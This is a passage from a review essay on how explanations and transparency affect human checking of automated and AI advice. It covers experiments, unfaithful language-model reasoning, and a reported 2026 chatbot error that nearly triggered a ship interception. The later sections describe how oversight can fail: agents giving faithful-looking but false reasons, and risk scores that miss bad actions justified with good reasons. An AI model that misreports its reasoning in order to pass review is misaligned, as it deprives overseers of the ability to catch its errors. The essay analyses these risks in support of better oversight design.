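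Margondai and Mouloua say that tests with people are under way. *How Should AI Explain?*, from the Knight Research Scholars Program at the same university, describes a suitable experiment in which participants take a working-memory test and then make medical triage decisions with low, "optimal", high or adaptive levels of explanation.

### Good arguments for wrong answers

In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues published an influential warning about explanations, *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* Their participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative, or answered law-school admission questions, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Many earlier experiments had used an AI more accurate than its users, so people who agreed with it more often would score higher, whether or not they had understood anything.

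When the AI was as accurate as the people using it, explanations did not make people more accurate, but did make them more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Signal detection theory would call this a change in response bias without a gain in sensitivity. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, add that even explanations written by people had this effect. On questions the AI got wrong, people who had its help did worse than people working alone.

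Later research with language models has had more mixed results. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) organised trivia tournaments for 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. On some questions, a team agreed on an answer, saw two agents' answers with their confidence and reasons, and then gave a final answer. By the researchers' count, teams gave up a right answer for a wrong suggestion only 1.7 per cent of the time, and failed to take up a right suggestion only 3.9 per cent of the time. Knowing the subject and committing to an answer first probably protected them, though it also made some of them stubborn. When one of the two agents agreed with a team's wrong answer, the rate of missed corrections rose to 64.5 per cent.

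Explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped players abandon wrong answers 12 per cent more often. But players tended to trust explanations because of superficial features, such as quotations, although coherent reasoning was a better sign that the answer was right. Quoting the question may therefore help an agent persuade people even when its answer is wrong.

A useful explanation can help a player spot an agent's mistake, as in a tournament question about which element is midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One agent set out the right method but got the sum wrong, and answered carbon with 93 per cent confidence. The other answered nitrogen with 87 per cent confidence. A player who went by confidence would have chosen carbon, but one who knew that boron is number 5 and fluorine number 9 could find the mistake in the first agent's reasoning in a few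 seconds.

### When checking is easier than doing the task

Vasconcelos and colleagues think explanations failed in earlier experiments because checking them took about as much work as doing the task. For example, someone answering a question about a passage has to read the passage. A written explanation gives her more to read, and she still needs the passage to check the explanation. She may reasonably decide to accept the system's answer without checking it.

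On this view, people weigh the effort and reward of checking against those of simply agreeing. Under the earlier checking rule, an explanation reduces wrong acceptances if it makes c, the effort of a check, much smaller. This is most likely when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to follow.

The researchers tested this with 731 people who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Their five studies changed the costs and benefits in turn:

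- **Harder mazes (340 people).** With easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers equally often with and without explanations, as in earlier research. With harder mazes, people who saw explanations accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's answer.
- **Easier explanations.** Two studies varied how hard the explanations were to understand. Easier explanations reduced wrong acceptances more.
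- **Higher pay (114 people).** People accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them more.
- **The value of an explanation (76 people).** The last study estimated what explanations were worth to people in money. They valued them more when the maze was hard or the explanation was easy.

Explanations are especially well suited to mazes. Finding the exit without help means trying one dead end after another, but if an explanation draws the whole path, a person only has to check that the line doesn't cross a wall. In Tatasciore and colleagues' vehicle task, by contrast, students had to check the graph against the map number by number.

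The maze studies therefore show when to expect Bansal's result rather than refuting it. They also leave out the competing demands of command work. Participants solved one maze at a time, whereas an operator who stops to check a route has other drones to watch. An explanation that is easy to check in a quiet minute may take too much attention when the operator is busy.

Experiments on diagnosing spacecraft faults also fit the idea that explanations are most useful when the work is hard. In *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, people performed worse when the evidence left the diagnosis uncertain, and the most advanced explanations were particularly helpful in those cases. This is a counterexample to the view that operators always need short explanations, since someone who can't work out what is wrong has good reason to read a long one.

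Another approach is to make people think before they accept an AI's advice. Zana Buçinca and two colleagues tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), for example by making people wait for the AI's explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that such measures led people to accept less wrong advice but also less right advice, so they seem to have made people more cautious without clearly improving their judgement. People also performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least.

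### Lower trust ratings

Explanations may make people think less of a machine, and *Understanding the influence of AI autonomy on AI explainability levels* (Hauptman, Schelble and colleagues, 2024) reports an effect of this kind. In the study, 44 people, most with some experience of information technology, each set up a simulated computer network with an AI teammate. The participant connected the cables, and the AI, which was really a researcher following a script, configured the devices.

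Everyone did the task twice. In one version, the AI only announced when it was starting and finishing a job. In the other, it also showed the commands it was using and explained why. Participants then rated their agreement with statements about it, from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree":

| Average rating | Little explanation | More explanation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI | 1.96 | 1.77 | 0.04 |
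| Competence of the AI | 1.84 | 1.67 | 0.02 |

Explanations did not significantly change how aware participants felt of the AI's actions or how well they thought they understood them. Hauptman and colleagues suggest that too many messages during the task may have hurt trust.

The ratings are strangely low, though, for an AI teammate that a researcher was operating from a prepared script. An average below 2 means that people mostly disagreed that the AI was trustworthy or competent, even in the version they preferred. The answers may have been coded in reverse, with 1 as strong agreement, in which case people trusted the AI more when it explained more. Nothing in the paper confirms this, but the result needs to be replicated before anyone designs a system around it.

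Even if the ratings are correct, they don't show that people relied on the AI less. The researchers did not measure how often participants checked its work or followed bad advice. One of the three trust statements was "I did not feel the need to monitor the autonomous agent's actions". Someone who disagreed with it after reading the explanations may have become more watchful, which a designer worried about complacency would want.

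In other experiments, ratings have both understated and overstated how much an explanation helped. In Wright's first convoy experiment, people trusted RoboLeader least in the version that led them to accept the fewest wrong recommendations. In *Minecraft*, novices and experts alike thought better of the robot when it showed its decision tree, although seeing the tree made neither group faster. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human-Autonomy Teaming Task* (Boyer, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) has a better design for finding such conflicts. It compares types of explanation in one simulator on performance, workload, trust, situation awareness and preference, so a designer can see whether the type people like also helps them.

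### False reasons and known weaknesses

An explanation can also be false. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) describe a "misinformation effect" of explanations in *Don't Be Fooled*. A false explanation can do harm even when the advice is right. Suppose the route-planning agent rightly brings drone 3 home early because its battery is low, but the text beside the route gives wind as the reason. The operator accepts a good route but learns the wrong reason for it, so on the next calm day she expects the drone to stay out longer than it can.

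An accurate account of the machine's weaknesses can show people which recommendations to check, which a reason for one recommendation may not do. Rieger, Schindler and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task*, found that such explanations helped people who were controlling a changing process with AI support. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, tested a related idea with an AI that predicted people's incomes. Participants made better decisions when they had information about how well the AI performed, and they were better at judging how far to trust it when it conveyed its strengths and weaknesses. The control task is closer to an operator's work because predicting incomes involves no time pressure.

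The checking rule shows why this information can be so valuable. Suppose the agent plans 1,000 routes and gets five wrong. Four of the five are among the 50 routes it plans just after an airspace closure has changed. As before, a check takes 30 seconds and catches 80 per cent of errors, and a bad route wastes 40 minutes of searching. The operator's options are:

| What she checks | Time spent checking | Searching time saved | Net gain |
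|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All 1,000 routes | 500 minutes | 160 minutes | −340 minutes |
| The 50 routes after a change | 25 minutes | 128 minutes | 103 minutes |

If she knows only that the agent gets five routes in 1,000 wrong, her best choice is to check nothing. Also knowing when the errors happen would let her catch most of them in less than half an hour, even if the explanations of individual routes stayed the same. Srivastava and colleagues' Mars experiment is consistent with this example: people accepted fewer of the adviser's errors when they could see the weather that caused them. But someone has to find the weakness first, and an operator who has learned to check only those 50 routes will probably miss the fifth error.

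### What to put beside a route

These experiments suggest that an explanation is most likely to reduce wrong acceptances if the operator can check it against something else, if checking takes less effort than doing the work herself, and if it points to where the advice may fail. Four lines that a designer might put beside a route do very differently by these standards:

| Text beside the route | Can the operator check it? | How much effort does it take? | Does it point to a likely error? |
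|---|---|---|---|
| "Safest and fastest route" | Only by planning the route again | A lot | No |
| "Confidence: 93 per cent" | Not from one route | None to read, many routes to test | Only if low figures go with errors |
| Every waypoint, with the limits it meets | Yes | About as much as planning the route | Somewhere in the list |
| "Uses the airspace map from 13:30" | Yes, against the latest notice | A few seconds | Yes, if the closure has changed |

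As the convoy task suggested, operators still need some training to use the last line. They may also stop reading it if it appears beside every route. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of research on human-AI teams, reports that constant explanations create friction and that explanations work better when triggered by something specific, such as low confidence or a high-risk action. The machine's own confidence may be a poor trigger. When players and agents disagreed in the trivia tournaments, the agents' confidence predicted who was right barely better than chance. The age of the map is a safer trigger because the program can calculate it without assessing its own output. The program could highlight the line whenever the map is more than half an hour old or a route passes close to the edge of a closure.

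## Do the results hold for trained crews and present AI systems?

Most participants in the experiments on explanations were students or online volunteers with an hour or two of practice. Ship's officers and military pilots have a much better idea of what a sensible plan looks like, so they may catch a bad plan without any explanation, or get more out of a short explanation. But they usually have more to do than a student in a laboratory. The few studies of professionals have conflicting results on whether transparency helps, and differences in how busy the participants were may explain much of the conflict.

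### Ship's officers

In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness* (2024), van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues tested 34 navigators with an automatic system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The navigators had to interpret the system's output in 16 traffic situations, at two levels of complexity. Four versions of the display differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

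More transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without raising their workload. Complex traffic lowered awareness, raised workload and slowed understanding, and more transparency cancelled out its effect only for comprehension (level 2 awareness). However, when the display included the system's reasoning, the navigators took longer to understand its decisions and plans, and van de Merwe and colleagues warn developers to be careful with such displays when time is short.

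This is good evidence that professionals can use these displays, but weaker evidence that they would catch more mistakes, because their job in the experiment was to understand the system, not to look for its mistakes. Some of the gain in awareness was also predictable, as with the robotic mule.

An officer who sees an unexpected manoeuvre may have another one in mind and want to know why the system didn't choose it. Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, developed *contrastive* explanations to answer that question. Their planner gives each possible manoeuvre τ in a traffic situation S a cost,

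φ(S, τ) = f₁(S, τ) + f₂(S, τ) + … + f₇(S, τ).

The seven terms include collision risk, compliance with the rules for preventing collisions at sea, and departures from the planned course and speed. The planner proposes the manoeuvre with the lowest total. To explain the choice, the program compares it with an alternative, finds the term on which the proposal has the biggest advantage, and translates that term into something a navigator can picture.

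Suppose the planner proposes a turn to starboard, and the officer would have slowed down instead. The costs might be:

| Term | Turn to starboard | Slow down | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 10 | 45 | −35 |
| Collision rules | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| Departure from planned course | 20 | 0 | +20 |
| Departure from planned speed | 0 | 15 | −15 |
| Total | 30 | 65 | −35 |

The turn's largest advantage over slowing down is its lower collision risk, so the screen might show the officer that turning keeps her ship 0.6 nautical miles from the nearest vessel, while slowing down would bring it within 0.2. She can check those distances against her own radar in a few seconds.

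The explanation is one-sided, though, because it covers only the terms on which the program's proposal does better. It would never show that the turn takes the ship off its planned course. If the program's estimate of the other ship's speed is wrong, both distances will be wrong and the text will still favour the turn. The Western Australian vehicle displays had a similar weakness, since they usually supported the program's recommendation when it was wrong.

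Four experienced marine officers tried the system. Each saw four encounters, two with a single vessel and two with several, and accepted or declined the proposed manoeuvre. Jose and colleagues report that the explanations helped the officers understand the system's objectives and were most valuable with several vessels, but could also increase workload. A sample of four can show little more than that the idea is worth pursuing. Even if all four had found the explanations helpful, the share of all such officers who would find them helpful could be as low as 47 per cent (the one-sided 95 per cent confidence limit). The simulation also gave the planner perfect knowledge of where the other vessels were, so the officers had no position errors to catch.

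Jose and colleagues suggest showing explanations on demand or only in certain situations. Showing them on demand may be riskier, because the students in Tatasciore's study asked for more information mainly when a mission looked difficult, and a mission can look easy even when the recommendation is wrong.

### Pilots with four tasks at once

The strongest evidence against transparency in studies of professionals comes from the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) tested 24 qualified Army aviators on a set of four simultaneous tasks, much like the set used in the 1993 complacency experiments. A program estimated each pilot's workload to determine when automation should take over some of the work.

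The researchers varied two features of the program. A *transparent* display showed the automation's state and the reasons for its actions, while an *opaque* one did not. Handovers were either *voluntary*, with the pilot's consent, or *forced*. Every pilot flew one session with each of the four combinations.

The transparent display raised workload (p = 0.002), although the researchers had expected the opposite. Pilots with that display multitasked less efficiently and monitored the systems less well. They also scored lower on comprehension and projection than they did with the opaque display (p = 0.005). Whether handovers were voluntary had an even larger effect on awareness. By the researchers' measure, it accounted for about 58 per cent of the variation in how well pilots kept their comprehension through a change of control. Trust depended mainly on whether handovers were voluntary (p =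 0.002), and transparency did not significantly change it (p = 0.098).

An opaque display with voluntary handovers worked best overall, and a transparent display with forced handovers worked worst. Vogl and colleagues recommend opaque displays as the default, with more information on demand or in selected phases of flight.

This is the opposite of what the navigators' experiment would suggest, and the attention account of complacency may explain why. The navigators only had to read the display, while the aviators had to divide their attention between it and four other tasks. The same account would also explain why workload so rarely rose in the vehicle experiments, since some paused the scenario or gave people nothing else to do while they decided.

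The results do not fully support the recommendation of opaque displays, at least for systems that give advice. The aviators saw why the automation was taking over a task, but not reasons for a recommendation that might be wrong, so the experiment can't show whether such reasons would justify the extra workload. Each pilot also had only one session with each combination, and the benefit of the fuller display appeared only in the later missions of Tatasciore's second experiment on choosing displays.

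One apparent benefit is also ambiguous. Vogl and colleagues report that voluntary handovers reduced "over-monitoring", meaning that pilots gave less attention to a task while the automation was doing it. They count this as better calibrated trust, but it could also be the beginning of complacency, depending on how often the automation is wrong and how serious the consequences of a missed error are. Moray and Inagaki's objection applies to claims that people check too much as well as to claims that they check too little.

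The result on handovers fits a concern in *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* (Midwood, 2026). Midwood argues that a system that abruptly takes control because it infers overload may startle the pilot and undermine later reliance on it, and proposes support that increases in small, reversible steps. Under combat time pressure, Midwood expects a recommendation with its rationale, confidence and next action to be more useful than an exhaustive explanation. These are proposals for experiments. A pilot who wants even that much text might still be worse off with it, as the Army aviators were.

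Neither the navigators nor the aviators worked as a crew. The licensed operators in Jamieson and Skraaning's nuclear simulator did, and their awareness rose with more automation, though the automation never failed. In Skraaning and Jamieson's experiments on transparency in nuclear control rooms, the results varied with the form of transparency. Neither the navigators' result nor the aviators' can therefore be assumed to hold for professionals in general. A crew could also have one member check the machine while the others do the work, and the studies of individuals can't show how well that would go.

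### Stated reasons and real ones

In nearly all of these experiments, the explanation accurately described how the machine, or the researchers' script, had reached the recommendation. RoboLeader recommended detours because of the hazards it named. The Western Australian Recommender made mistakes, but its graph showed the mistaken sums. Jose's planner explains its manoeuvres with the same costs it used to choose them.

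Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it describes what produced the answer. An agent built on a language model can write out its reasoning fluently, but nothing guarantees that this text describes the computation behind its answer. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, call such reasoning traces "frequently unfaithful", citing two papers from 2023 and one from 2025. They regard monitoring these traces as a promising but fragile form of oversight.

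A system can faithfully report a reason that is wrong. It can also give a false reason for a good decision, as in the earlier example where drone 3 came home because of its battery but the text gave wind as the reason. A researcher could expose the false reason by setting the wind to calm and seeing whether the drone still comes home. The operator can't run that test because she sees only one decision and one reason.

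The most promising explanations so far were short facts that an operator could check, such as "Uses the airspace map from 13:30". These lose much of their value if a language model writes them. Suppose the agent plans 100 routes after an airspace closure changes, and five of them follow the old boundary. The agent has both maps in its working text, so it could plan with the old one and cite the new one. If the operator compares every line with the latest notice and notices 80 per cent of the discrepancies, she gets these results:

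| Accuracy of the line | Bad routes caught (of 5) | Share of approved routes that are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Right for every route | 4 | 1.0% |
| Wrong for a quarter of the bad routes | 3 | 2.1% |
| Wrong for all five bad routes | 0 | 5.0% |

In the last case, the line is still right for 95 of the 100 routes, but the operator catches none of the agent's mistakes because the line is wrong whenever the agent is. The average rate of faithful explanations could therefore look reassuring in an evaluation even when the explanations don't help her catch mistakes. She needs to know how often they are faithful when the agent has made a mistake, which is harder to measure because mistakes are rarer.

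She would also be better off if the agent didn't write the line. The software that supplies the map could record which version it sent and print the time itself. That would prove only what the agent received, not what it used. For closed airspace, though, an ordinary program can also test whether the route crosses the boundary. The operator could save her attention for questions that a simple program can't settle, such as whether the north bank still matters more than the south.

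Conklin and colleagues describe one study as the only long-term study of analysts working with language models in a live security operations centre, where staff watch computer networks for attacks. The analysts used the models to make sense of events and gather context, not to make final judgements. The study similarly advises that such systems present evidence rather than recommendations. This gives a person something to check besides the model's explanation of its own behaviour, although a model that selects the evidence can still leave out something important.

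### More reasoning than anyone can read

Even faithful reasons don't help if nobody has time to read them. Conklin and colleagues cite a survey in which security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, or one every 19 seconds. The teams couldn't deal with 67 per cent of them and reported that 83 per cent were false alarms. When AI agents investigate the alerts, each investigation adds a chain of reasoning for someone to review.

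Their example is a submarine technician who helps track other vessels and plan the use of weapons. In their concept, the technician also watches a security display for a network of nearly a thousand devices. Signs of a break-in appear in the same list as a notice that a printer is out of date. The crew can't fix some of the faults at sea, and others never clear. After enough of these, the technician stops believing the display and stops looking at it.

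The technician ignores the machine because it is so often wrong, which is nearly the opposite of complacency about reliable automation. Either way, nobody checks when it matters. More explanation, the usual remedy for complacency, could make this problem worse by giving the technician more to read.

Conklin and colleagues propose to route each reasoning trace according to two estimates: how risky it is, and how much attention the technician can spare. Software would estimate the second from data the submarine already records, without sensors on the person. For example, more than 15 nearby contacts, or three manoeuvres in an hour, would count as high load. Depending on both estimates, the system would do one of four things:

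- handle the trace itself and keep a record
- show the technician the riskiest step
- ask for a review of the whole chain
- send it to specialists on shore, if the submarine can communicate.

They acknowledge that they have not yet tested whether these data predict how well people review, and they would regard a negative result as worth publishing. Their design also excludes the volume of non-cyber alerts from the rules for estimating load, partly because an attacker might influence such signals, but they later list "the alert volume itself" among the system's inputs. An attacker who could make the technician seem overloaded might cause the system to show fewer low-value alerts, and could then try to disguise the attack as one of them.

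The system could also make technicians complacent. A technician who sees only what the software selects may start approving it without thinking, especially when busy. Conklin and colleagues recognise this risk, so they want the system to save every trace it handles without the technician for later audit, and to make the technician review a sample at regular intervals.

The arithmetic of such sampling is discouraging. Suppose a group of agents takes 300 actions an hour, three of which contain a serious error. One person can review 20 actions an hour and catches 80 per cent of the errors she looks at. If she picks actions at random, she catches

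3 × (20 ÷ 300) × 0.8 = 0.16 errors an hour,

or about one every six hours. If a risk score puts two of the three errors among the 20 actions she reviews, she catches 1.6 an hour, ten times as many. But the score may depend on the agents' stated reasoning or confidence. If the agents give bad reasons for their bad actions, the score will find them; if they give good reasons for bad actions, it won't.

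Random reviews are still useful because they can reveal errors that the score misses. Suppose she spends five of her 20 reviews an hour on randomly chosen actions that the software would have handled alone. After 60 hours she has checked 300. If she found no errors, and would have noticed any there were, she can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 100 of these actions is bad. Showing that fewer than one in 1,000 is bad would take ten times as long, and by then the developer may have replaced the model.

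These calculations treat each action as separate. An agent that works for hours on one task can make an early mistake and build on it, so when a reviewer looks at step 80, its only fault may be that it relies on a false result from step 3. Experiments with one recommendation at a time give almost no guidance on how well people would catch such a mistake. The trials of RoboLeader and the Recommender also date from a time when the hard part was deciding whether to trust one piece of advice, whereas someone supervising many agents must first decide which advice to look at.

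### A false report about a ship

In September 2026, CNN reported that a chatbot's mistake had nearly led to a military operation. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. The intelligence report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and the military made plans to intercept the ship. According to CNN's sources, armed personnel were preparing to board it and aircraft were already in the air when officials discovered the mistake and called off the operation.

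*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises CNN's reporting that a Special Operations Command analyst queried the chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. AI also wrote up this conclusion for the analyst in the usual format for intelligence reports. CNN could not determine what the ship was really carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. CNN's account relies on four unnamed sources, one of whom called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

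For the question of complacency, the important facts are who checked what:

| People | Reported | Not reported |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst | Queried a chatbot about the cargo and used AI to write the report | Whether the analyst compared the answer with the manifest or other evidence |
| Those who received the report | Began planning an interception | Whether they knew that AI had helped produce it, or asked for the evidence |
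| Officials just before the operation | Looked into the underlying intelligence and found the error | What made them look, and whether such a check was routine |

Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN's report that officials "dug deeper" only just before the planned operation. Someone may have had a lucky suspicion, or a final review may have worked as it should, though rather late.

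Keating (2026) writes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that the incident "would appear to be a textbook example" of automation bias, but also that nobody outside knows exactly how the analyst used AI or how the error came to light. Keating describes automation bias partly as a rise in the share of errors attributable to humans as systems become more automated, which is not what researchers usually mean by the term. The analyst may have accepted the chatbot's answer without checking it, checked the evidence and misread it, or had too little evidence to tell that the chatbot was wrong.

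Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers failed to question their data long before AI. Schneider thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of where the data came from. This is a plausible account of how such mistakes happen, but it is based on general experience, not knowledge of this case.

The operators in the experiments were looking at a machine's recommendation, whereas the people who received the report were reading what looked like a colleague's work in a format they knew. Schuler notes that the format apparently made the report look like a conventional intelligence product. CNN's account that officials *found* AI had helped generate it suggests that at least some of them had not known. If so, this was primarily a gap in team situation awareness. They needed to know where the claim about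 the cargo came from to judge how likely it was to be wrong, and only the analyst knew.

By the checking rule, almost any amount of checking would have been worthwhile, because a mistaken boarding could have led to a conflict with China. So it is reasonable to say that the organisation should have checked earlier. But we can't say that any particular person was complacent without knowing what that person knew and could have looked at. According to Schuler, CNN found no single standard for verifying AI-generated information across the military and intelligence agencies, so each reader may have assumed that someone else had verified it. That would resemble social loafing, but nothing reported shows that it happened.

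*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that, two days before CNN's story, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. Much of the concern was about speed and old data. Keating describes continuing questions about the role of Palantir's Maven Smart System, an AI command-and-control system, in the bombing of an elementary school in Minab, Iran. The strike killed more than 150 people, mostly children, and outdated data was the likely cause. The school was one of about 1,000 targets that US forces struck on the first day of the war. Palantir has since changed the system so that it rechecks its underlying intelligence before making recommendations.

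Showing people the age of RoboLeader's data had not helped them. If the system rechecks old data itself, people don't have to interpret a time stamp, but they depend on the machine to detect when its information is out of date. Keating's account doesn't cover how much the people who approved the Minab strike knew about the age of the data, or how much time they had.

Three senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to examine both incidents. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish either failure, and that their letter refers only to a "potential" AI hallucination in the ship incident. An investigator with that access could check which files the analyst and the later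 readers opened, and when, before they passed the report on. Bahner and colleagues collected the same kind of record in their laboratory.
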